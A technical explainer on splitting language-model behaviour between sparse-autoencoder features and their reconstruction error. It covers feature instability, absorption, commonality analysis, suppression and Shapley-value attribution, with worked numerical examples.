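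Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, isolated shrinkage in a toy model that represents 22 features in 8 dimensions. Bal kept the choice of active features fixed and re-optimized their strengths. This raised the strengths by 22.5% and closed 91% of the reconstruction gap for an SAE with a penalty on strengths, but changed the strengths by only 0.05% for a TopK SAE. But in a one-layer language model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that correcting the strengths removed the shrinkage and closed only a small part of the gap to their improved SAE design. They conclude that the penalty also leads the SAE to learn worse directions.

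Even without correlation, the error can depend on the features. Suppose an SAE has a feature for Paris but none for the Louvre. The Louvre comes up on 40% of the tokens about Paris and on no others, and both true features have strength 1 when present. The direction with the smallest squared error is then

y(Paris) + 0.4 y(Louvre)

The error is +0.6 y(Louvre) on Paris tokens with the Louvre and −0.4 y(Louvre) on other Paris tokens. These average to zero, so least squares has made the error uncorrelated with the feature's strength. But the error is still nonzero only when the feature is active, and the label "Paris" is less accurate because the feature now includes part of y(Louvre). Shi and colleagues describe this merging of correlated features in narrow dictionaries, which Chanin and colleagues named hedging.

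Even when γ is near 1, the reconstruction ĥ and the error e may be correlated along the directions that affect a particular behaviour. γ sums their overlap over all directions, so a positive correlation along one direction can cancel a negative one along another. The least-squares property holds for the SAE's training text, but prompts that provoke refusals or lies may be quite different. For a linear readout y = w·ĥ + w·e, the relevant quantity is the covariance of w·ĥ and w·e on the prompts under study.

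Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts can create correlations that the whole error doesn't have. Take a single number h = ĥ + e, where ĥ has variance 8, e has variance 2 and the two are uncorrelated. The best linear prediction of e from h is 0.2h, so

- the linear error is 0.2ĥ + 0.2e
- the nonlinear error is 0.8e − 0.2ĥ

The part of the SAE error e that is linearly predictable from the activation h, and the nonlinear error left over, each contain a piece of the reconstruction ĥ, with opposite signs. Engels and colleagues found that ĥ linearly predicts 50% of the variance of the nonlinear error in one SAE, but they warn that this may be misleading because the nonlinear error is partly a function of ĥ by definition. A similar problem affects predictions of e from h. If e makes up 20% of the variance of h and is uncorrelated with ĥ, h can predict 20% of the variance of e simply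 because h contains e. Some of the reported R² for the error vector must come from this overlap, especially for SAEs with large errors.

### What it means to explain variance

An SAE counts as explaining variance whenever its reconstruction reproduces that variance, whether or not the features it uses are real, stable or correctly labelled.

The first difficulty is that the features that seem most important may not reappear when an SAE is retrained with a different random seed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which found the SAEs that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% outside one dominant direction, also compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. It ranked each SAE's features by how much the loss rose when a feature was set to zero. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked features had no close match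 in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

This happens because many combinations of features can add up to the same dominant direction, and each run finds a different one. The features in each combination also point partly in other directions, but these unwanted components cancel when the features are summed. Removing one feature leaves the others' unwanted components only partly cancelled. In four models, removing only a feature's component outside the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100% of the average increase in loss caused by removing the whole feature. The feature's high ranking therefore came mostly from cancelling the unwanted components of other features, not from contributing to the dominant direction.

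Training the SAE with that direction removed, then adding the direction back afterwards, raised the share of top features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. It also reduced the error outside the direction by up to 33.9%. Leaving features aligned with the direction out of the ranking is a remedy that takes less compute. On a test that required switching a model's preference between "is" and "are", this correction raised the features' success rate from 0 to 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B, and by less than ten percentage points in GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B.

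Not every model has this problem. In two Gemma-2 models, 87% and 92% of the top features already had a match. For the released Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs, the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction was only 1.02 to 1.05 times the reported one, so the findings of Engels and colleagues are probably not an artefact of a dominant direction. SAEs with unmatched features may also produce similar reconstructions. Shi and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which unstable features from different runs lay largely in the same subspaces, so the division of h into ĥ and e may be more reproducible than the list of features in ĥ.

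Labels can be wrong even when e is zero. Shi and colleagues present a construction by Chanin and colleagues in which one feature, such as the word "short", occurs only together with a more general one, such as a word starting with S. An SAE can give the specific feature a direction that already includes the general one, so that the general feature does not activate on "short". The reconstruction is still perfect, and the sparsity penalty is lower because one feature is active instead of two. This is called absorption, and Chanin and colleagues found a case of it in Gemma-2-2B. A feature for words starting with S did not activate on "short", and removing the feature for "short" lowered the score of the correct first letter, relative to the average of the other letters, by more than 6. An analysis that relied on the labels would miss where the model kept the spelling information, and measuring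 e would not reveal the mistake.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an SAE must find the true features to reconstruct activations well. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some features far more frequent than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. The features in ĥ were mostly not the ones that had produced the activations.

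Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B while holding some of the weights at or near random values. The table gives the variance explained by JumpReLU SAEs with about 160 active features per token.

| What training could change | Variance explained | Variance left in the error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 85% | 15% |
| Decoder directions only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to random starting values | 79% | 21% |
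| Everything except the encoder directions | 60% | 40% |
| Everything except the decoder directions | 58% | 42% |

A similar SAE with nearly random decoder directions scored 0.88 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. The score measures how accurately a language model can predict, from a feature's description, whether a text activates the feature. A high score therefore doesn't show that training found the directions used by the model being studied.

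The nearly random SAEs are less random than they sound, though, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each decoder direction turn by up to 37 degrees, and the encoder could change freely. They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained SAE. The results look close partly because they are given as variance explained. The unexplained share was 21% compared with 15%, which is 1.4 times as large, and with entirely random decoder directions the error was 2.8 times as large as the trained SAE's. Some causal tests show a clearer difference between trained and random SAEs. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which an SAE with a frozen random decoder was much worse than trained ones at controlling how GPT-2 Small completes sentences about who gave something to whom.

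These findings weaken the assumption that ĥ is the part of the activation we understand and e the part we don't. A behaviour could depend entirely on ĥ and still be unexplained if the features in ĥ are arbitrary or mislabelled. Much of e may also consist of ordinary features that a larger dictionary would include.

### Meanings of "dark matter"

Engels and colleagues call the variance in activations that SAEs leave unexplained "dark matter". Shi and colleagues point out that the literature uses this term for at least three quantities with different denominators.

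| Quantity | Fraction of what | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Variance that the reconstruction misses | Variance of activations at one layer | Up to 35% for Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Influence that passes through error nodes | Weighted paths from input to output in a graph of the computation | 39% for an 18-layer model |
| Prompts without a satisfying explanation | Prompts that researchers tried to explain | About three quarters for Claude 3.5 Haiku |

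The first two values are similar by coincidence. They come from different models, and no known formula converts one quantity into the other. The size of an error does not determine how many influential paths it lies on. The third value depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as satisfying, which they describe as hard to quantify. None of the three values measures the share of a behaviour that e carries. Measuring that share requires comparing runs of the model with and without e.

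Even statements about variance alone can refer to different quantities. Engels and colleagues summarize their second regression as showing that h linearly predicts about half of the error vector. Shi and colleagues note that this figure is an average of R² over the entries of e, which may differ from the predictable share of the error's total variance. For example, suppose e has two entries, one with variance 9 and an R² of 0.2, the other with variance 1 and an R² of 0.8. The average R² is 0.5, but the regression predicts only 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 of the total variance of 10, or 26%.

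## Commonality analysis: unique and shared explained variance

An SAE's reconstruction and its error often carry some of the same information about a readout. Commonality analysis splits the variance that a regression explains into a part unique to each block of predictors and a part shared by two or more blocks.

Commonality analysis dates from the 1960s. Researchers often built regressions by adding one variable at a time, and credited the first variable with all the explained variance it shared with later ones. *A Development of Multiple Regression for the Analysis of Routine Data* (Newton and Spurrell, 1967) proposed quantities called elements, which are calculated from a limited number of regression equations and help in choosing variables. Their *Examples of the Use of Elements for Clarifying Regression Analyses* (1967) applied elements to two industrial studies. Nathans, Oswald and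 Nimon also trace the method to Mood in *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression* (2012), a review of ways to measure a variable's importance. Mood's *Macro-Analysis of the American Educational System* (1969) models public schools with regression equations. The inputs include pupils' abilities, parental support and school quality, which tend to vary together, and the outputs include academic achievement. The method is also called elements analysis or components analysis, according to *Commonality Analysis* (2001).

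### The formulas

For the features F and the error E, a researcher fits three regressions of the readout: on F alone, on E alone and on both. Subtraction then gives

- U_F = R²(F,E) − R²(E), the features' unique part
- U_E = R²(F,E) − R²(F), the error's unique part
- C = R²(F) + R²(E) − R²(F,E), the common part

The two unique parts and the shared part, C, add up to R²(F,E). Each block's R² on its own is its unique part plus C. The unique part is how much R² increases when that block is added last.

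With k blocks, any group of them may share explained variance, so there is one term for every non-empty group, or 2^k − 1 in all. If a researcher divides the features into refusal features (1) and other features (2), and keeps the error as block 3, there are seven terms: three unique parts, three for pairs, and one for all three blocks,

C(1,2,3) = R²(1) + R²(2) + R²(3) − R²(1,2) − R²(1,3) − R²(2,3) + R²(1,2,3)

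Five blocks need 31 terms and 31 regressions. The signs are easy to get wrong. Nimon, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Erratum*, corrected one in their published formulas for four predictors. Treating each of an SAE's 16,000 features as a block is infeasible because the number of terms would have more than 4,800 digits. But subdividing the features leaves U_E unchanged and only spreads C over more terms.

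### Two correlated predictors

The case of one predictor per block shows where the common part comes from. Let x₁, x₂ and the readout y each have mean 0 and variance 1, let ρ be the correlation between x₁ and x₂, and let

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise

where the noise is uncorrelated with both predictors. Together the predictors explain

R²(1,2) = β₁² + β₂² + 2ρβ₁β₂

The correlation of y with x₁ is β₁ + ρβ₂, because x₁ also stands in for part of x₂. A single predictor's R² is its squared correlation with y, so

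R²(1) = (β₁ + ρβ₂)² and R²(2) = (β₂ + ρβ₁)²

Subtracting R²(2) from R²(1,2) cancels every term except those in β₁², and the same happens for the other predictor:

U₁ = β₁²(1 − ρ²) and U₂ = β₂²(1 − ρ²)

The factor 1 − ρ² is the fraction of each predictor's variance that the other cannot predict. What remains of R²(1,2) is the common part,

C = ρ²(β₁² + β₂²) + 2ρβ₁β₂

The term ρ²(β₁² + β₂²) is never negative, but 2ρβ₁β₂ can have either sign. The second term is the covariance term from the earlier split of a linear readout's variance, expressed as a fraction of the total.

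In the earlier example with variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 1, the unique parts are 43% and 11%, and the common part is 46%. The common part is larger than the 29% due to covariance because each contribution also predicts some of the other's variance. In the earlier shrinkage example, the two contributions are perfectly correlated, so both unique parts are zero and the common part is 100%.

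### Suppression

Now let ρ = 0.5, β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = −0.3. The two predictors together explain 0.36 + 0.09 − 0.18 = 0.27 of the variance. The rest of the split is

- U₁ = 0.36 × 0.75 = 0.27
- U₂ = 0.09 × 0.75 = 0.0675
- C = 0.25 × 0.45 − 0.18 = −0.0675

The correlation of y with x₂ is −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0, so x₂ explains nothing alone. Yet adding it to x₁ raises R² from 0.2025 to 0.27. The reason is visible if we rewrite the equation as

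y = 0.6(x₁ − 0.5x₂) + noise

The quantity in brackets is the part of x₁ that x₂ cannot predict. x₁ mixes variation that matters for y with variation that doesn't, and x₂ lets the regression subtract some of the irrelevant variation. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor. Nathans and colleagues describe two general signs of suppression: a negative common part, and a predictor with a substantial coefficient but a near-zero correlation with y.

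Textbooks often explain shared variance with Venn diagrams, which *Visualizing Multiple Regression* recommends for teaching R² and partial correlation. The common part, C, is drawn as the area where the circles for y, x₁ and x₂ all overlap. An area cannot represent a negative C, which is possible because C is a difference between R² values. Here, the circle for x₂ could not overlap the circle for y, because R²(2) = 0, yet it would have to share a region of 0.0675 with y to represent its unique part.

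Predictors can be correlated even when their common part is zero. With the same coefficients and ρ = 0.8, C is 0.64 × 0.45 − 0.288 = 0, because sharing and suppression cancel.

An SAE's mistakes can turn its error into a suppressor. Suppose the readout equals a feature's true strength s, which has variance 4, and the SAE's estimate is s + n, where n is a mistake unrelated to s with variance 1. The reconstruction contributes s + n to the readout and the error contributes −n. The features alone explain 80% of the variance, the error alone explains none, and the two together explain all of it. The features' unique part is therefore 100%, the error's is 20%, and C is −20%. The error's unique part might be misread as information about the behaviour, but the error only corrects the reconstruction.

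A well-trained SAE without a penalty on strengths would output 0.8(s + n) instead. Its reconstruction and error would then be uncorrelated, so the common part C would be zero. This holds only for text like the training text. If s has variance 1 on the prompts under study, C for the same SAE is −44%.

### The same subtractions with ablation

In the loss example with substitutes, each unique part is the component's effect when added last, which is 5 for the features and 0.5 for the error. The common part C is 7.5 + 3 − 8 = 2.5, or 31% of the total. For the complements, C is 2 + 0 − 8 = −6. When v(∅) = 0, C is always the interaction I with its sign reversed.

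Commonality analysis uses the same arithmetic for ablation results as for R², but the common part has a different meaning. In regression, it measures how far a new predictor could use the features instead of the error, or the reverse, because the remaining coefficients are refitted when either is dropped. In ablation, it measures how far the existing model makes this substitution, because the model is not retrained and its later layers process what remains with the weights they already have.

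Ablation can also give negative unique parts, which least squares cannot do on the data used for fitting. In a linear regression, C is zero whenever the blocks are uncorrelated, but in an ablation it may not be. For example, the factors of the earlier product y = a × b are independent, so linear regression gives a common part of zero, but removing the factors on an input with a = b = 1 gives a common part of −1.

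### Uses in neuroscience and robotics

Neuroscientists call the same subtractions variance partitioning and use them to compare what different models predict about brain activity. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (Kolling and Toneva, 2026) uses one interpretable block and one opaque block, which resembles the split between features and error. The opaque block is the activation at layer 15 of Meta's LLaMA2-7B. The interpretable block, SCRIBE, scores each word in context on 65 named properties, such as motion, duration or pleasantness.

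Kolling and Toneva used brain scans of seven people listening to stories. They predicted the activity of each voxel, a small volume of brain tissue, from LLaMA2-7B, from SCRIBE and from both together. They trained on nine stories, then squared the correlation between predicted and measured activity on a tenth story.

| Whole-brain average | Squared correlation |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B alone | 0.039 |
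| SCRIBE alone | 0.028 |
| Both together | 0.039 |
| Common part | 0.028 |
| Unique to LLaMA2-7B | 0.011 |
| Unique to SCRIBE | 0.0007 |

The common part is 71% of the variance that LLaMA2-7B explains and 98% of the variance that SCRIBE explains. The other 29% of LLaMA2-7B's figure may come at least partly from its longer context rather than from information that SCRIBE's properties cannot express. LLaMA2-7B had access to 256 to 512 preceding words, while SCRIBE had a window of only 10 tokens. A block's unique part depends on how good the other block is, so a larger SAE dictionary could likewise reduce U_E without any change in the language model.

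A unique part may reveal little about a variable that has near-duplicates, as the results for single properties show. Removing the most important property, Number, lowered the common part by about 3%. Removing the 20 top-ranked properties together lowered it by 27%, although their separate effects add up to 17%. When only one of two correlated properties is removed, the other can make up for much of the loss. Ranking SAE features by their unique parts would similarly understate the importance of features that come in groups.

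Two blocks may also share variance because both correlate with something uninteresting. Kolling and Toneva found that the number of content words heard during each scan raised the correlations between all the properties they studied, though the pattern of correlations was largely semantic. Prompt length could similarly raise the correlation between features and error.

Other studies report only the unique parts relevant to their question. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (Thorat, Doerig and colleagues, 2025) compared vision networks by how well they predict which scenes produce similar activity in a person's visual cortex. The other networks explained little or no variance beyond what the best one explained. The study's regression did not allow negative coefficients, which affects suppression. In the numerical example above, this constraint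 would set β₂ to zero, reducing x₂'s unique part from 0.0675 to zero. The constraint makes negative common parts less likely, but it also misses some real improvements in prediction.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) partitioned the activations themselves in robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. When the instruction named a different object in a familiar simulated scene, four policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. Yet linear probes, tested on two of the policies, identified the newly named object almost perfectly from the activations.

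To find out how fine-tuning had changed those activations, Jiang and colleagues factorized them into 12 components that the model had in common before and after fine-tuning. For each component they computed

- U_scene = R²(scene, target) − R²(target)
- U_target = R²(scene, target) − R²(scene)

At every layer Jiang and colleagues analysed from the second onward, fine-tuning raised U_scene and lowered U_target for all 12 components. This fits the robots' tendency to act on the scene rather than the instruction, but Jiang and colleagues say it does not establish a causal link. The explained variance is that of the activations, not the robots' actions. If every target had appeared equally often in every scene, the two factors would have been uncorrelated and the common part zero. Experimenters can arrange this for scenes and targets, but not for an SAE's reconstruction and error.

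### Estimating the parts

The formulas assume that the three R² values are accurate. With large blocks they often aren't, and the subtractions can magnify the mistakes.

A least-squares regression on n prompts, using p predictors unrelated to the readout, still explains a fraction p/(n − 1) of the readout's variance on average. For 100 predictors and 1,001 prompts, this is 10%. Once a block has as many predictors as there are prompts, it can fit any readout perfectly. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, ĥ and e each supply 3,584 predictors, so on 1,000 prompts, ĥ alone, e alone and the two together would normally all have an R² of 1. The unique parts would then be zero and the common part 100%, whatever the model was doing.

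Researchers therefore use ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, and calculate R² on data held out from fitting. On such data, adding a block can make predictions worse, which makes the block's unique part negative. *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models* (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The study recorded activations while models processed video-game footage under an action prompt, which asked for the next action, and a reasoning prompt, which asked for step-by-step analysis. It then used the activations to predict the brain activity of 32 people playing the games. For UI-TARS, a model trained to operate software and games, the action prompt's unique part was 25.6% of the explained variance, the reasoning prompt's was −8.2% and the common part was 82.4%.

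Oota and colleagues interpret the negative value as redundancy, but a redundant block has a unique part of zero. The reported parts imply an R² of about 0.055 for the action activations alone and 0.051 for both blocks together, so the larger regression predicted new data worse than the smaller one. Overfitting is a likely reason, because with the model's full 3,584 dimensions and their four time lags, the joint regression would have 28,672 predictors and only 1,365 time points to fit them.

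Whenever the joint R² comes out too low by some amount δ, both unique parts are too low by δ and the common part is too high by δ. This produces a false impression of shared information. The difference between the unique parts is not affected, because the joint R² cancels:

U_F − U_E = R²(F) − R²(E)

The asymmetry that Oota and colleagues found between action and reasoning therefore still holds despite the problem with the joint regression, but it contains no information beyond the two separate R² values. They say the contrast between UI-TARS and a general vision-language model does not appear in raw prediction accuracy, but they measure raw accuracy by correlation. Measured by R², the asymmetry within UI-TARS is only a difference in accuracy.

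Kolling and Toneva used squared correlations, which hide some failures of this kind. A squared correlation is never negative, and it can be high even when the predictions have the wrong scale or sign. On new data, 1 minus the ratio of squared error to total variance is a stricter measure.

A single ridge penalty can also treat the blocks unequally. For a predictor with variance s² that is uncorrelated with the others, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares coefficient by s²/(s² + λ), if λ is the penalty per data point. Predictors with small variance therefore shrink more. Suppose one predictor from ĥ has variance 4, one from e has variance 1, the two are uncorrelated, and each can explain 30% of the readout. If the joint regression uses λ = 1, it multiplies the coefficients by 0.8 and 0.5 and explains 28.8% + 22.5% = 51.3% of the variance instead of 60%. If the single-block regressions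 have negligible penalties, the result is

| | Correct value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to the features | 30% | 21.3% |
| Unique to the error | 30% | 21.3% |
| Common part | 0% | 8.7% |

Giving each block its own penalty in the joint regression, and tuning both penalties on separate data, largely avoids this. A very large penalty on one block effectively removes it, so the search for the best pair of penalties includes the single-block regressions. The joint regression should then do no worse than either block alone, apart from noise in the tuning.

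### A regression for features and error

None of these studies uses an SAE's error as a block, and the regressions of Engels and colleagues predict the error itself, not a behaviour. But the method would apply directly. For the truth experiment of Tiwari and colleagues, for example, a researcher could record ĥ, e and the logit difference M just before the answer on several thousand statements, then regress M on ĥ, on e and on both together. The test set should contain whole statements, on topics absent from the training set, because a regression could score well by memorising if near-copies of a statement appeared in both sets. Repeating the analysis with the values of M shuffled would show how large each part becomes by chance.

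The researcher would have to choose whether to represent the features by ĥ or by their 16,000 individual strengths. Using the strengths lets the regression give every feature its own weight, so it can in principle explain more. However, the later layers receive only ĥ, and a linear readout of ĥ fixes each feature's weight at w·dᵢ. The strengths are therefore suitable for building a detector, while ĥ is closer to the information available to the model.

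The joint regression can weight ĥ and e differently, whereas the later layers receive only their sum, h. A fourth regression, on h itself, would show whether this matters. If M were exactly linear in h, this regression would explain as much variance as the joint one. A much higher R² for the joint regression would mean that the SAE's nonlinear encoder had supplied information about M that a linear function of h cannot express.

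Another version takes less compute because it avoids the large regression. The gradient of M with respect to h gives a direction g for each statement, and g·ĥ and g·e serve as the two predictors. With only two coefficients to fit, there is little risk of overfitting. But the gradient describes the model's response to small changes in h, and the error is often not small.

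## Shapley values: averaging over orders of removal

Commonality analysis leaves the common part C undivided. A researcher who wants two shares that add up to the total has to divide C between the blocks, and the Shapley value gives half to each. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. It is now one of the most popular ways to divide a model's prediction among its inputs.

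### The formula and its axioms

Suppose that a researcher starts with d parts absent and restores them one at a time. If the set S is already present, part i contributes v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value φᵢ is the average of this contribution over all d! orders. Many orders have the same S before i, so we can also write it as a sum over sets:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

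The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. Reversing an order of restoring parts gives an order of removing them, so averaging over orders of removal gives the same result. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) notes that the value can be read as the payoff from either joining a group or leaving one.

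Shapley proved that, when v(∅) = 0, only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The parts' values add up to v of all the parts together.
- **Symmetry.** Two parts that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- **Dummy.** A part that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- **Additivity.** If v is the sum of two value functions, each part's value is the sum of its values under the two.

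For features and error, the proof takes only a few lines. Any v on two parts is the sum of three simpler value functions:

- one worth v(F) whenever the features are present
- one worth v(E) whenever the error is present
- one worth the interaction I only when both are present

In the function worth v(F), the error is a dummy, so efficiency gives the whole amount to the features. By the same reasoning, the error gets all of v(E). In the function worth I, the parts are symmetric, so each gets half. Additivity then gives

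φ_F = v(F) + I/2 and φ_E = v(E) + I/2

Since v(F) = U_F + C, v(E) = U_E + C and I = −C, this is the same as

φ_F = U_F + C/2 and φ_E = U_E + C/2

In the loss example with substitutes, the unique parts are 5 and 0.5 and the common part is 2.5, so the features get 6.25 and the error gets 1.75, or 78% and 22% of the total reduction of 8. For the complements, where C is −6, the features get 8 − 3 = 5 and the error gets 6 − 3 = 3.

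We can't tell from these two numbers whether the parts interact. Subtracting one formula from the other gives φ_F − φ_E = v(F) − v(E), so the Shapley values depend only on the total and on the difference between what the parts achieve alone. A model in which the features always reduced the loss by 6.25 and the error always reduced it by 1.75 would have no interaction, but its Shapley values would be the same as those of the substitutes. A researcher who reports Shapley values should therefore also report C or I.

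Giving each block half of the common part C can also assign a large share to a block whose unique part is close to zero. In the brain-scan study by Kolling and Toneva, the 65 interpretable properties had a unique part of 0.0007, and the common part was 0.028. The properties' Shapley value would be about 37% of the explained variance, although removing them would reduce the explained variance by less than 2%.

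### Older uses in regression

Statisticians were averaging over orders before machine learning took up the idea. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) traces one version to a 1980 book by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. The method in that book adds the predictors to a regression in every possible order. For each predictor, it averages the increase in R² when that predictor is added. This average is the Shapley value with v(S) = R²(S).

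In 2014 Art Owen extended the method beyond linear regression by using

v(S) = Var(E[y | x_S])

This is the variance of the best possible prediction of y from the inputs in S, linear or not. The resulting Shapley values are never negative, because extra information cannot reduce the variance that the best prediction explains. If the inputs are independent, the Shapley value divides the variance due to each interaction equally among the inputs involved. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) argues that such shares make inputs easy to rank, because they sum to one and account for interactions and correlations.

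The axioms do not determine v, and different choices can give different shares. Take the earlier readout y = a + b, where the features' contribution a has variance 4, the error's contribution b has variance 1 and their covariance is 1. With R² as the value function, the features get 66% and the error gets 34%. If v(S) is instead the variance of the sum of the contributions in S, each part's Shapley value is its covariance with y, which gives 71% and 29%. If the covariance of a and b were −1, the error would get 12.5% under the R² rule and 0% under the covariance rule. Owen and Prieur point out that the covariance rule can also give negative values.

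### The grouping problem

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, consider d perfectly correlated predictors, each with variance 1, and an outcome that depends on only one of them, Y = βZ₁ + noise. The first predictor in any order explains everything the predictors can explain, and the rest add nothing. Each predictor comes first in 1/d of the orders, so Z₁'s Shapley value is β²/d, which is close to zero when d is large. They think β² would be a more sensible answer and propose a measure that gives it by treating the predictors as independent, but they concede that this measure can't be estimated from data in which the predictors never differ.

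Suppose an SAE's error carries the same information about a refusal as each of d − 1 duplicate features. The error gets 1/d of the credit if each feature counts separately, but 1/2 if the features are grouped into a single block, even though the model, the SAE and the prompts are the same. The Shapley value therefore violates the earlier requirement that subdividing a part should not change the shares.

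The effect depends on how the parts interact. The table shows the error's Shapley value, out of a total of 8, when the features in the earlier loss examples are grouped into one or more blocks.

| Feature blocks | Substitutes: any block can do all the features' work | Complements: the error needs every block | Complements: the error needs any one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2 | 4 |
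| 9 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| 99 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 5.94 |

With m feature blocks, the error comes first in 1/(m + 1) of the orders and last in the same fraction. If the error is a substitute, it contributes 3 when it comes first and 0.5 otherwise, so its value falls towards its unique part of 0.5 as m grows. If it needs every block, it contributes 6 only when it comes last, so its value falls towards zero, even though removing it from the intact model still takes away 6. Subdividing the dictionary therefore moves credit away from the error in both cases, but it moves credit towards the error if any one block is enough to make the error useful.

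Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) derive the same effect in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, for a model with inputs A and B and an exact copy of B. Counting the copy as a separate input changes the credit given to both A and B, although the model's predictions stay the same. If B is a legally protected characteristic and its copy is not, two fairness audits of the same model could reach different figures for B, depending on whether they count the copy.

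An SAE's features can be treated as one block or subdivided in many ways. In the SAE for Gemma-2-9B-IT, about 91 features are active on an average token. If removing a feature means setting its strength to zero, the inactive features are dummies and get a Shapley value of zero. Treating each active feature as a separate part still leaves 92 parts, including the error. An exact calculation would then need v for 2⁹² sets, or about 5 × 10²⁷, so a researcher would have to sample orders at random. If all the features form one block and the error forms another, an exact calculation needs only four runs.

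The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a version of the Shapley value for grouped players in 1977. The Owen value averages only over orders that keep the members of each group together. Suppose the substitutes' features consist of two exact duplicates, F₁ and F₂. The plain Shapley value includes orders such as F₁, E, F₂, in which the error comes between the duplicates, and gives the error 1.33. The Owen value, with the duplicates grouped, excludes these orders, so the error comes before both features half the time and after both half the time. It therefore gets (3 + 0.5)/2 = 1.75, the same as when the features are treated as a single block. The features divide the other 6.25 equally.

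Groups can also contain smaller groups. A researcher could put features and error at the top level, then divide the features into topics and the topics into single features. The error's share would then not depend on how finely the researcher divided the dictionary. But the researcher still chooses the top level. The error may contain many unlearned features, and no axiom requires treating them all as one part and the whole dictionary as the other.

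### Conditional and interventional values

The earlier choice between predictive and interventional credit also applies to Shapley values for a single prompt. The conditional value function gives predictive credit. It averages the readout y over real activations that have the part in question:

v(F) = E[y | ĥ]

The interventional value function keeps this prompt's reconstruction and combines it with error terms e′ drawn from other prompts, whatever their reconstructions were:

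v(F) = E[y(ĥ + e′)]

The two functions agree when the parts are independent, which an SAE's reconstruction and error generally are not.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the difference for a linear model. Let x_F and x_E be single numbers that summarise the features and the error, each with mean 0 and variance 1, let ρ be their correlation, and let y = β_F x_F + β_E x_E. The interventional Shapley value of the error is β_E x_E. The conditional one is

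φ_E = β_E x_E + (ρ/2)(β_F x_E − β_E x_F)

Suppose the error has no effect on the later layers, so β_E = 0, and that β_F = 1, ρ = 0.8 and x_F = x_E = 2. The readout is then 2. The error's interventional Shapley value is 0, but its conditional Shapley value is 0.8, or 40% of the readout, because knowing the error helps to predict the features.

Variance shares, like conditional values, can give credit to an input the model doesn't use. Owen and Prieur calculate that an unused input gets ρ²/2 of the variance if its correlation with the only used input is ρ, which is 32% when ρ = 0.8. They defend equal credit in the extreme case where each of two inputs determines the other, because the output is then a function of either one alone. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) calls credit for unused inputs "Shapley's joke", treats it as a drawback,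 and recommends also computing proportional marginal effects. For two parts, these divide the total in proportion to the unique parts, so an unused input gets nothing. In the substitutes example, the error's share would be 9% instead of 22%. The rule doesn't work well for ablation, where a unique part can be negative.

An input that the model never uses can still change v, so crediting it does not break the dummy axiom. Rozenfeld accepts this but rejects conditional values on causal grounds. If x₁ causes x₂, it makes sense to credit x₁ first and give x₂ only what it adds. If x₂ causes x₁, the order is reversed. The conditional Shapley value for two inputs is the average of these two answers, so it treats a correlation as causation in both directions. The interventional value corresponds to setting an input by hand, which breaks its link with the others.

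People who favour conditional values usually have a different purpose. Kumar and colleagues cite Adler and colleagues, who want an audit to detect an input that stands in for a protected characteristic, even when the model uses only one of the two. For a split between features and error, Rozenfeld's argument is stronger if we want to know what the model uses. The SAE computes both parts from h, so neither causes the other, and the later layers receive only their sum.

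Interventional values also have a weakness, since they can depend on how the model extrapolates to inputs unlike any in its training data. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model whose third input is always the product of the first two. Replacing the third input with a value from another case breaks that rule. They also cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on the artificial combinations a Shapley method gave them, so the explanations looked fair. In a language model, the sum of one prompt's ĥ and another prompt's e′ may be just as unnatural. Encoding that sum with the SAE would generally give neither ĥ as the reconstruction nor e′ as the error.

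Rozenfeld replies that these are practical problems of sparse data and poor extrapolation, whereas conditional values are flawed in principle. This is less reassuring for an SAE, because each error term comes from the same activation as its reconstruction, so more data would not supply the missing combinations.

### Objections to the average itself

Even with an agreed value function, a Shapley value is an average of effects that may differ widely. In the substitutes example, removing the error raises the loss by 0.5 if the features are present and by 3 if they are absent. The error's Shapley value is the average of these, 1.75, but no two of the four runs differ in loss by that amount. Kumar and colleagues object more generally that changing one input produces only one of the contributions in the average, so the value does not predict the result of any particular action.

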